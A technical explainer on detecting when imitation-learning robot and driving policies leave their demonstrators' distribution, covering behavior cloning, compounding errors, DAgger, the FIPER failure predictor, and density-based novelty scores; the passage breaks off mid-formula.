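# Detecting when a learned imitator of human behavior has left its demonstrators' distribution

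## What an imitator learns and why it needs a run-time monitor

Imitation learning is a way of programming a machine by example. People, called demonstrators, carry out a task while a recorder stores what they perceive and do. A training procedure then fits a model, called the imitator, that produces similar actions from similar inputs. Engineers have built imitators that steer cars since the late 1980s. Imitation learning is now also used to train robots that fold laundry and, in a looser sense, language models, which learn to continue text that people wrote.

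The recorded demonstrations cover only some of the situations an imitator will meet. In other situations it still produces an action, because a neural network returns an output for any input, but nothing in its training makes that action match what a demonstrator would have done. A run-time monitor is a second program that checks for such situations while the imitator operates and can stop the machine or hand the decision to a person.

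### Behavior cloning

The most widely used method is behavior cloning, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as a reduction of imitation to ordinary supervised learning. The demonstrations become a list of pairs, each with an input $s_i$ (a camera image, say) and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took. The model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize the log loss

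$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result approaches the demonstrators' distribution of actions given the input. If seven drivers in ten brake at a certain amber light, the model should brake there with probability 0.7. Some imitators instead output a single number, such as a steering angle, and train on squared error. They learn the average of what the demonstrators did, which can be an action that no demonstrator took.

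The loss is an average over inputs that the demonstrators encountered. A low loss, even on demonstrations kept out of training, is very weak evidence of how the imitator will behave on any other input.

### How small errors compound

An imitator's actions affect its next input, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next. If an imitator steering a car drifts slightly to the right, its camera view differs slightly from those in the recordings it learned from, so it steers a little worse and drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

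*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an imitator trained to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The demonstrator, a near-optimal planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The imitator sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position missing from the demonstrations, and often stayed stuck there. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help.

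The same paper restates Ross and Bagnell's standard bound. Let a rollout (one complete run of the imitator) last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own states. Then the imitator's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate on the states that the imitator itself reaches, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is a small constant if the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake is irreversible, which makes the second bound no better than the first.

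For an error rate of 0.001 and a rollout of 1,000 steps, the first bound is $1{,}000^2 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$, which allows every step to be wrong. The second bound, with $u = 1$, is 1.

The bound of 1,000 is only an upper limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a learner that can never recover from an error. It makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and then loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With the numbers above, the chance of at least one error is about 63%, and the expected loss is about 368 steps out of 1,000. For small $\epsilon T$, the expected loss is close to $T^2\epsilon/2$. It grows with the square of $T$ because a longer rollout gives the learner more chances to make an error and more steps to lose afterward.

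Later theory shows that the growth can be milder than this or much worse. Foster and colleagues prove that behavior cloning with the log loss achieves linear growth without any corrections if the demonstrator is deterministic, the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, and the imitator uses the same policy at every time step. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators' shortfall, scaled for task length, did not grow with the horizon.

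Robot movements are a harder case, because a continuous action almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so the $\epsilon$ of the classic bound is no longer meaningful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a smooth, deterministic imitator can have error that grows exponentially with the horizon, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. The paper's construction does not apply to less simple imitators, or to demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states. The $T^2$ bound therefore describes how errors can compound, but it does not reliably predict how much error a particular robot will make.

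### Correcting the imitator on its own states

The second bound requires a low error rate on states that the imitator reaches, so the obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations in those states. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It trains an imitator on the demonstrations, runs it, and has the demonstrator label each state the imitator visits with the action they would have taken. It then adds the labeled states to the data, trains again, and repeats the process.

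In a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, a kart trained by behavior cloning kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps the human demonstrator added, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per training round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

DAgger is difficult for human demonstrators. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer using feedback from the vehicle, and that their labels get worse when their steering has no effect or only an intermittent one. In their variant, the human driver watches, takes the wheel when the car enters a region that looks unsafe, and keeps it until the car is safe again. The new training data comes only from these recoveries.

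These corrections usually end when training does, and a new kind of obstacle or a moved camera can then lead to states that appeared in none of the rounds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) argues for monitoring because a deployed robot has to cope with open-ended variation and shifts in its inputs as well as compounding errors.

### Robot policies and language models as imitators

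Many current robot imitators generate actions from random noise. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict the noise that has been added to a recorded sequence of actions. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in repeated small steps, with camera images as a further input. Ten steps took about 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Different starting noise can lead to different actions. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the policy went around the block on the left in some rollouts and on the right in others, and kept to one side within each rollout.

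Flow matching is closely related but has a simpler formula. Training mixes noise $z$ with a recorded action sequence $A$ to form $A^\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau A$, for a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the direction $A - z$ from the noise to the recording. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a robot model, follows the learned direction from noise to actions in four steps.

Both methods usually output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions predicted together. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk without taking in new observations, and then the policy predicts the next one. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough chunks keep errors from compounding exponentially when the physical system is stable without feedback. For systems that are not, they recommend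 adding noise to the demonstrators' actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries. However, in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors and found that neither playing out the rest of the chunk nor replanning consistently shrank them.

A vision-language-action model puts this machinery on top of a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model feeds a smaller network that generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching, at up to 50 actions a second. At that rate a chunk lasts one second, so a monitor that checks once per chunk could be up to a second late. Black and colleagues also note that training only on clean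 demonstrations does not teach recovery, because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes. Some newer systems are no longer pure imitators. For example, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) also learns from its own attempts at the task.

Broad training data has not removed the problem. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

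Language models trained on human text fit the same description. The input is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything a person would have written. Simchowitz and colleagues note that because tokens are discrete, errors compound at most polynomially in the length of the text, which is a better guarantee than in robotics. Chat models are usually trained further on human ratings or rewards, which moves them somewhat away from imitation.

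### The parts of a monitor

A monitor consists of a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a number computed from the input, the proposed action or the imitator's internal activity. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. In response, the machine stops or declines to answer, or a person takes over.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a run-time monitor for a racing simulator. A second network uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the imitator's steering angle differs from a reference driver's by more than a set tolerance. This probability is the monitor's score, and when it exceeds a cut-off, the reference driver takes over. The reference driver was a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's state, which made it a more dependable fallback than most real machines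 have.

Each part can fail separately. Even with a good score, the monitor can miss failures if the threshold is too high, and a timely alarm doesn't help if nobody is free to respond. A score also measures only one thing, and an unfamiliar input does not by itself mean that the imitator will do something no demonstrator would. Conformal calibration sets the threshold statistically, using runs kept out of training. Kelly and colleagues set it less formally, by logging the score each time a human driver took over and averaging the last quarter of the entries.

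### Missing data and differing drivers

Many scores measure uncertainty, and they are easy to misread if the reader doesn't distinguish between two sources of it. Suppose a broken-down car stands in the middle of a wide road, and half of the demonstrators pass it on the left and half on the right. A good imitator gives each side a probability of one half, and more recordings would only confirm the split. This spread in the demonstrators' behavior is called aleatoric uncertainty.

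If the same broken-down car is on a snow-covered road and the recordings contain no snow, several models that fit the recordings equally well may steer in quite different directions, because the data gives no reason to prefer one over another. Demonstrations in snow would make their steering more similar. Uncertainty that comes from missing data is called epistemic.

A monitor that raised an alarm at any spread of actions would stop the car on the dry road, where passing on either side is fine. A lack of spread doesn't mean the car is safe, either. A single model trained on squared error would average left and right and steer straight at the broken-down car, and its output would show no sign of uncertainty.

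Kelly and colleagues designed a score, which they call doubt, to detect inputs for which training data are sparse. They trained a group of networks and computed how much the networks' outputs varied on the same input. They expected this variation to be high where data are sparse because they assumed that such a group approximates a well-understood statistical model.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

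The table lists nine invented rollouts of a robot carrying a glass to a shelf. A run is bad if the glass breaks. The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5.

| Run | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | 0.92 | 9 s |
| B | bad | 0.71 | 18 s |
| C | bad | 0.55 | 33 s |
| D | bad | 0.30 | none |
| E | good | 0.62 | 14 s |
| F | good | 0.45 | none |
| G | good | 0.25 | none |
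| H | good | 0.20 | none |
| I | good | 0.10 | none |

The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs that raise an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The miss rate is the share of bad runs that raise no alarm, 0.25. The true-negative rate is the share of good runs that raise no alarm, here 4 of 5, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that raise one, 0.20.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, is 0.775. It is more informative than plain accuracy when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm has 99% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

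AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score ranks bad runs above good ones, without using a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. The table contains $4 \times 5 = 20$ such pairs. Runs A and B each outscore all five good runs, C outscores four and D three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A random score would get 0.5. Even when the AUROC is high, a chosen threshold can still miss most failures.

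Detection time is the time from the start of a bad run to the first alarm. It averages 20 seconds over the three bad runs that the monitor caught. The average leaves out run D, which the monitor missed, so a monitor that catches only the easy failures can have a short average detection time. A true positive can also come too late to prevent harm. If the glass in run C broke at 30 seconds, the alarm at 33 seconds would not have saved it.

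## Unfamiliar inputs, unhuman actions and failed tasks

The designer of a monitor has to decide whether an alarm should mean that the input is unlike the demonstrations, that the imitator is about to do something no demonstrator would do, or that the run is going to fail. Researchers often use "out of distribution" loosely for all three. They tend to occur together, but each also occurs without the others, and a good detector of one can be a poor detector of another.

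### Three definitions

Let $p_D(s)$ be the probability of meeting input $s$ while the demonstrators are in control, and let $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a demonstrator responds to it with action $a$. The imitator's probabilities are $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, as before.

Input novelty means that $p_D(s)$ is very low. It doesn't depend on the imitator, so an input is equally novel whether the imitator handles it well or badly.

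Action deviation means that demonstrators would rarely or never take the imitator's action on that input. A low value of $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is not quite enough to establish this. If demonstrators choose among 200 equally good ways to grip a cup, each grip has a probability of 0.005, but none of them is odd. A better measure is how often a demonstrator's own action would be at least as improbable as the imitator's:

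$$\alpha(s,a) = \Pr_{A \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\pi_D(A \mid s) \le \pi_D(a \mid s)\big].$$

Each of the 200 equally common grips has $\alpha = 1$. If 199 demonstrators in 200 use one grip and the last uses another, the rare grip has $\alpha = 0.005$. A grip that nobody would use has $\alpha = 0$.

Task failure is a property of the whole run. A run fails if the robot doesn't reach its goal in the time allowed, and this definition doesn't depend on $p_D$ or $\pi_D$.

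A robot that works normally in a redecorated room has received an unfamiliar input, but it still acts as its demonstrators would and completes its task. One that opens a familiar drawer by hooking the handle with its elbow has completed the task using an action its demonstrators didn't use. A robot can also grip a glass exactly as a person would and break it because the glass has a crack that no camera could show.

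### Four test cases

| Case | Input novelty | Action deviation | Task failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wallpaper | yes | no | no |
| One small decisive cue | barely registers | yes | yes |
| Rare but deliberate action | no | borderline | no |
| Averaging left and right | no | yes | yes |

Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot puts up new wallpaper. Every camera image now differs from those in the demonstrations, but a person would load the dishwasher as before, and so would a well-trained imitator. A perfect novelty detector would still stop the robot at every step.

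An imitator can also act unlike a person when its input scores as familiar. For example, a delivery robot may find a small handwritten note on a familiar lift door saying that the lift is out of order. A person would look for another lift, but the imitator presses the button and waits. The input is strictly novel if no demonstration contained such a note, but practical novelty scores compare whole images or compressed summaries of them, and a note that fills 1% of the image hardly changes the score.

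Drivers rarely pull onto the pavement, but most would do it to let an ambulance pass, so $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is high when the ambulance is in view. A monitor would wrongly flag the action only if it ignored the input and compared the action with driving in general. Now suppose that one driver in 200 stops to let a pedestrian cross where the law doesn't require it. A faithful imitator should also stop about once in 200 such encounters, but an alarm that sounds when $\pi_D(a \mid s) < 0.01$ would sound at every stop. Lowering the threshold enough to allow these stops would also allow equally rare slips, because the definition accounts for how often drivers take an action but not why.

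The last case is the averaging imitator that drives straight at the broken-down car. The scene is familiar, so a novelty score stays low. No demonstrator would drive straight ahead, so $\alpha = 0$. Only a monitor with a good estimate of what demonstrators do on this input would catch the error before the crash.

### Why action deviation is hard to measure

Demonstrations can provide such an estimate for the broken-down car, because many of them show people passing one. They cannot do so for inputs they don't cover. The argument has five steps:

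1. The demonstrations consist of inputs that occurred with probability $p_D(s)$ and actions that people then took with probability $\pi_D(a \mid s)$.
2. The probability of obtaining any particular set of demonstrations therefore depends on $\pi_D$ only at inputs where $p_D(s)$ is above zero.
3. Imagine two groups of drivers who drive identically on dry roads. In snow, one group brakes early and the other never does. If it never snows during recording, both groups produce the same recordings with the same probability.
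4. No calculation on those recordings can reveal which group made them, and more recordings of dry roads don't help.
5. If the imitator brakes early in snow, its action is normal for one group and has $\alpha = 0$ for the other.

The demonstrations alone therefore cannot determine action deviation on a snowy road. Computing it requires an added assumption or new information. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave the answer open.

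No camera image ever occurs twice, so in practice everyone fills the gaps between recordings by assuming that similar inputs call for similar actions. This works well when only the wallpaper differs, but badly when a note on the lift changes what the right action is. A vision-language-action model adds further assumptions from its pretraining on web data, which may well include what people do in snow, but the demonstrations can't confirm whether those assumptions are right. The direct remedy is to ask a demonstrator, as DAgger does during training.

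It is circular to substitute $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi_D$ and raise an alarm when the imitator gives its own action a low probability, because the imitator samples its actions from $\pi_\theta$. The average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over those actions is the entropy of $\pi_\theta$, which measures how spread out the imitator's choices are. If the imitator gives a bad action 99% probability, that action raises no alarm.

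The averaging imitator illustrates the circularity. If half of the demonstrators pass left, coded as $-1$, and half pass right, coded as $+1$, the normal distribution that best fits their actions has mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0, the crash, and 0.24 at $-1$ and $+1$, the only actions the demonstrators took. The imitator therefore assigns the crash a higher likelihood than any human action.

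Held-out demonstrations would expose this error because the scene is familiar, but there are no demonstrations in snow to hold out. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single model's confidence can happen to track how well the training data cover a situation, but that by design it cannot reflect uncertainty about the one function the model has learned.

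### What novelty and uncertainty scores measure

Most monitors therefore use a stand-in, either the input's distance from familiar inputs or the model's uncertainty about its output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that, for image classifiers, neither stand-in reliably detects novelty, let alone failure.

They object to distances because training doesn't require a classifier to keep features that its task doesn't need. Features are the internal summary of an image from which the classifier computes its label. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a standard distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The note on the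 lift could disappear from an imitator's features in the same way if nothing in its training depended on reading notes.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor couldn't be trained this way, because its designer doesn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with this advantage, and with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error on a hard test set was more than 5%.

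A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Photographs that show several objects make it unsure which label to give, though they come from the same collection as its training data. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average over 14 models.

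The same thing happened with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It treated more than 95% of the examples from a second collection, SNLI, as familiar. Many of those misses are probably harmless, because SNLI uses the same three labels and a competent model may well label its examples correctly. The result suggests that the scores are poor at detecting novel inputs, but it gives little indication of how many errors they would miss.

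Directly estimating how probable an input is isn't fully reliable either. In Li and colleagues' simplest example, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. When one random value of each kind is compared, the unfamiliar one is less probable under a perfect model of the familiar values about 85.5% of the time. Calling the larger value unfamiliar is right 92% of the time, but that rule works only because the unfamiliar values lie to the right, which can't be learned from familiar data.

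They are also skeptical of epistemic uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, which fits a linear layer on fixed features, detection does get worse as data accumulate. The argument seems most convincing for models this simple, because enough familiar data determines their output everywhere. More flexible models that fit the dry-road recordings could still differ in their outputs on snow, however much of that data there is.

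Adding an "anything else" category helped only with novelties similar to the examples used to train it. A network given cups and skyscrapers as examples recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to ignore changes such as noise or a shift in position, so using the same networks to detect these changes works against the design. The wallpaper is one such change.

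These results transfer only partly to imitators. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane, but an imitator in an unfamiliar kitchen often has a good action available, so novelty is an even less direct sign of trouble for an imitator than for a classifier.

### FIPER: an alarm on inputs and an alarm on actions

Robotics researchers can partly avoid the identification problem by predicting task failure, which they can observe, instead of action deviation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that predicts failure only when a novelty score for inputs and an uncertainty score for actions are both high.

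The novelty score comes from random network distillation, a technique first developed to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning. It uses two neural networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. Training adjusts the predictor network $f$ until it reproduces those outputs on familiar inputs. Elsewhere nothing has forced the two to match, and they usually differ more. The score is the distance

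$$\lVert f(e) - g(e) \rVert,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the current observation, the list of numbers that the imitator's own image encoder computes from it. Römer and colleagues trained the predictor on 50 successful runs of the imitator in each simulated task and on 10 in each real one. "Familiar" therefore means similar to the imitator's own successes, which is not quite the same as similar to the demonstrations.

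Action-chunk entropy measures how undecided the imitator is. At each decision the monitor samples between 30 and 256 action chunks, depending on the task, and looks at where each would put the robot's gripper at every future step. It divides space into cells and counts how many samples fall into each. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples in cell $c$ at step $i$ of a chunk of length $H$, the score is

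$$-\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_{c} p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

Entropy handles the choice between left and right better than variance. Suppose half of the samples at one step lie in a cell at $-1$ and half in a cell at $+1$. Their variance is 1 and their entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight neighboring cells between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the variance falls to about 0.08 but the entropy rises to 3 bits. A variance score would therefore flag the sensible choice between two routes rather than the aimless spread.

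FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions and compares the totals with thresholds. Römer and colleagues tried three types of threshold. A constant threshold is based on the highest score in each successful calibration run. A band follows the average score over time and adds a margin. Both use conformal calibration, which here limits how often new successful runs from the same conditions raise an alarm but doesn't guarantee that failures are caught. A time-varying threshold treats each time step separately and is more sensitive, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms.

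### Five tasks and four kinds of run

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two with real robots. In simulation, a robot arm pushed blocks into boxes of the same color (400 test runs), an arm stacked blocks (800), and an agent pushed a T-shaped object into place (300). The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table, with 20 test runs each. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size of the blocks, the shape of the T, the position of the chair and similar details. The real-robot tasks had no test runs under familiar conditions.

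Success rates in simulation show that novelty and failure can be only weakly linked. About 40% of the 450 runs under familiar conditions failed, and about 41% of the 1,050 runs under altered conditions succeeded. An alarm that sounded on every altered run and no familiar one would have caught 77% of the failures, but its true-negative rate would have been only 0.38. "Familiar" here describes how a run was set up, and the imitator's own errors may have carried some of those runs into unfamiliar states.

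Römer and colleagues grouped the runs by outcome and condition and compared their average scores. A useful failure score should be higher for failures under familiar conditions than for successes under altered ones. Both of FIPER's scores met this test, though the action scores generally separated failure from success by a smaller margin. But averages can mislead. One of the four earlier monitors in the comparison, which measures distance to clusters of familiar embeddings, also gave failures clearly higher average scores, yet its true-negative rate was 0.24.

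The main results depend heavily on the threshold and the rule for combining the alarms. Detection time is given as a fraction of the longest allowed run.

| Rule | Threshold | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both alarms | constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Both alarms | time-varying | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
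| Either alarm | band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Either alarm | constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Either alarm | time-varying | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With the time-varying threshold, requiring both alarms caught 92% of failures but also stopped 35% of successful runs. Accepting either alarm caught every failure but stopped 95% of successful runs, hardly better than an alarm that is always on. FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the four earlier monitors. The researchers chose window lengths and threshold types for every monitor based on results in these same environments, so all of the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

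The preprint of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that FIPER caught all failures in both real-world tasks and 98% in the task with the T-shaped object, but 84% in stacking and 75% in sorting. The 92% average gives a task with 20 runs as much weight as one with 800. Weighted by the number of failures, the rate is about 86%.

The same breakdown casts some doubt on how much the novelty score contributes. Action-chunk entropy alone also caught 92% of failures on average, with a true-negative rate of 0.56 against FIPER's 0.65. Adding the novelty score raised the true-negative rate by 0.01 to 0.03 in the three simulated tasks. Most of the average gain came from the chair-pushing task, where it meant four or five fewer false alarms in about 13 successful runs.

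The sliding window has clearer support. When the monitor added up scores from the start of a run instead, it detected failures much later, and it detected them largely because failed runs last longer. When it used only the current score, it raised an alarm on most successful runs.

### When the imitator is confidently wrong

Under the "both" rule, the monitor raises no alarm when the entropy score is low, however strange the input is. If a robot encounters a new kind of obstacle and all of its sampled actions go straight through it, the novelty score triggers an alarm but the entropy score doesn't, so FIPER predicts success. The "either" rule would catch this case. Neither rule catches the averaging imitator in a familiar scene, because it returns the same action every time and its entropy is always zero.

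Römer and colleagues argue that failures are associated with unfamiliar inputs and undecided actions occurring together, and they cite the 92% figure in support. That figure uses the most sensitive threshold, at which a third of successful runs also show both signs. With the constant threshold, 93% of failures set off at least one alarm, but only 59% set off both at the same time. In roughly a third of failures, then, only one alarm went off, or the two went off at different times. Some of these failures may be confident errors, or the entropy may have stayed just below a strict threshold.

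The two alarms can also fail together, because FIPER computes its novelty score from the same embedding the imitator uses to choose its actions. This design makes sense because the encoder discards details that don't affect the task, such as wallpaper, and the monitor worked significantly better on embeddings than on raw images. But if the encoder also discards the note on the lift, the novelty score stays low and the imitator confidently presses the button. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they added a distance score to an uncertainty score. The sum did better for some models on one set of unfamiliar images but had no clear advantage on two other sets. No combination of scores can help where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

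In the rope-folding task, the small decisive cue was a twist in the rope about its own axis. The twist changed how the rope bent, but the camera images didn't show this until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back. FIPER caught these failures, but there were only two, and the rope's movement eventually made the problem visible. The result may not carry over to a cue that stays still, such as a note on a door.

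One way to catch confident errors is to check whether the task is progressing. Agia separates erratic failures, which a monitor can detect from inconsistent actions, from failures of task progress, which he detects with a vision-language model that watches the robot. A robot waiting at a broken lift acts quite consistently but makes no progress. Römer and colleagues object that such checks raise an alarm only after something has visibly gone wrong. At the lift, the delay wastes a few minutes, but a car steering at an obstacle may not have time to avoid it after a late alarm. Where failures could injure people, Römer and colleagues suggest acting on either alarm alone instead, with the constant threshold. In their tests, this interrupted 57% of successful runs and still missed 7% of failures.

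## Density and distance scores for unfamiliar inputs

FIPER's input alarm is one of many ways to measure how much an input differs from the demonstrations. One of the earliest came from Dean Pomerleau, who developed ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using camera images. In the early 1990s he trained the network to output a copy of its input image along with a steering direction. It copied familiar kinds of road well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor copy was a sign that the steering might be unreliable.

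### Reconstruction error

Di Palo and Johns (2020), in *SAFARI*, use a similar check for robot arms. They train a denoising autoencoder, a network $g$ that receives a recorded state with random noise added and has to output the state without the noise. The score is the squared error

$$e(x) = \sum_i \big(x_i - g(\tilde{x})_i\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy copy of $x$. It tends to be small for states like those in the demonstrations and larger elsewhere. Random network distillation also turns a network's error into a novelty score, and Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, use it to decide when a demonstrator should take over during training.

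SAFARI also uses another network to predict how each action will change the state. The monitor averages the error over the states it expects the imitator to reach, and stops the robot if the average is too high. It can also add a small correction to each action to steer the robot back towards familiar states. Using predictions should trigger the alarm earlier, but the network that makes them is trained on the same data, so they are probably least accurate in unfamiliar states, where the robot most needs them.

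A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an input is familiar, since a blank wall is easy to reconstruct whether or not it appeared in the demonstrations. This problem is worse for probability density, even though density seems like a more principled score.

### Estimating density with a normalizing flow

The obvious test for input novelty is to estimate $p_D(s)$ and flag the input when the estimate is low. For images, $p_D$ is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. This space has 3,072 dimensions for color images of 32 by 32 pixels.

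A normalizing flow is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length, in a way that it can exactly reverse. Training adjusts $f$ so that the transformed images follow a standard normal distribution, whose density $p_z$ has a simple formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

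The first term is the density at $z$, the point $f$ maps the image to. The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around the image. If $x$ is a single number and $f(x) = 2x$, an interval of length 1 becomes an interval of length 2 that holds the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

### Unfamiliar images with high density

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap totals about 3,300 bits, and the flow assigned a typical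 house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. Images of one solid color had the highest density of all. A flow trained on house numbers gave animals and vehicles a lower density, so the effect ran in only one direction.

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is about contrast. House numbers have roughly the same average image as CIFAR-10 but vary less around it, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. For a simplified flow that stretches space equally everywhere, they derive an approximate formula for how much higher the average log density of the new images is:

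$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c} \alpha_c^2\,(V_c^{\text{train}} - V_c^{\text{new}}).$$

Here $V_c$ is the total variance of the pixels in color channel $c$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the normal distribution, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the trained network. For the three channels, $V_c$ was 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers. The house numbers have lower variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher density for them whatever the network learned. Turning photographs greyer also raised their density, as the formula predicts. A flow trained on a kitchen robot's raw camera images might therefore assign a higher density to images taken through a fogged lens than to clear images of the kitchen.

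In a space with many dimensions, the data lie far from the point where density is highest. Take a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in each. It is densest at the origin, where its density is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, times the density at a distance of 31.6. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. About 99.7% of samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7. Samples almost never fall near the origin, because the much larger volume of space at a distance of about 31.6 outweighs the lower density there.

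Density also depends on how the data are encoded. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue for this reason that even a perfect density model can't guarantee that a detector will find anomalies. Suppose the brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density $1.5\sqrt{x}$. A bright pixel ($x = 0.81$) then has a density of 1.35 and a dark one ($x = 0.09$) has 0.45. If the camera stores $x^2$ instead, the change-of-variables formula gives 0.83 for the bright pixel and 2.5 for the dark one. Storing $x^2$ preserves the same information but reverses which pixel looks unusual.

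### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

If samples avoid the densest region, a monitor should treat a density that is too high as just as suspicious as one that is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this idea into a test. They take a batch of $M$ inputs and compute

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

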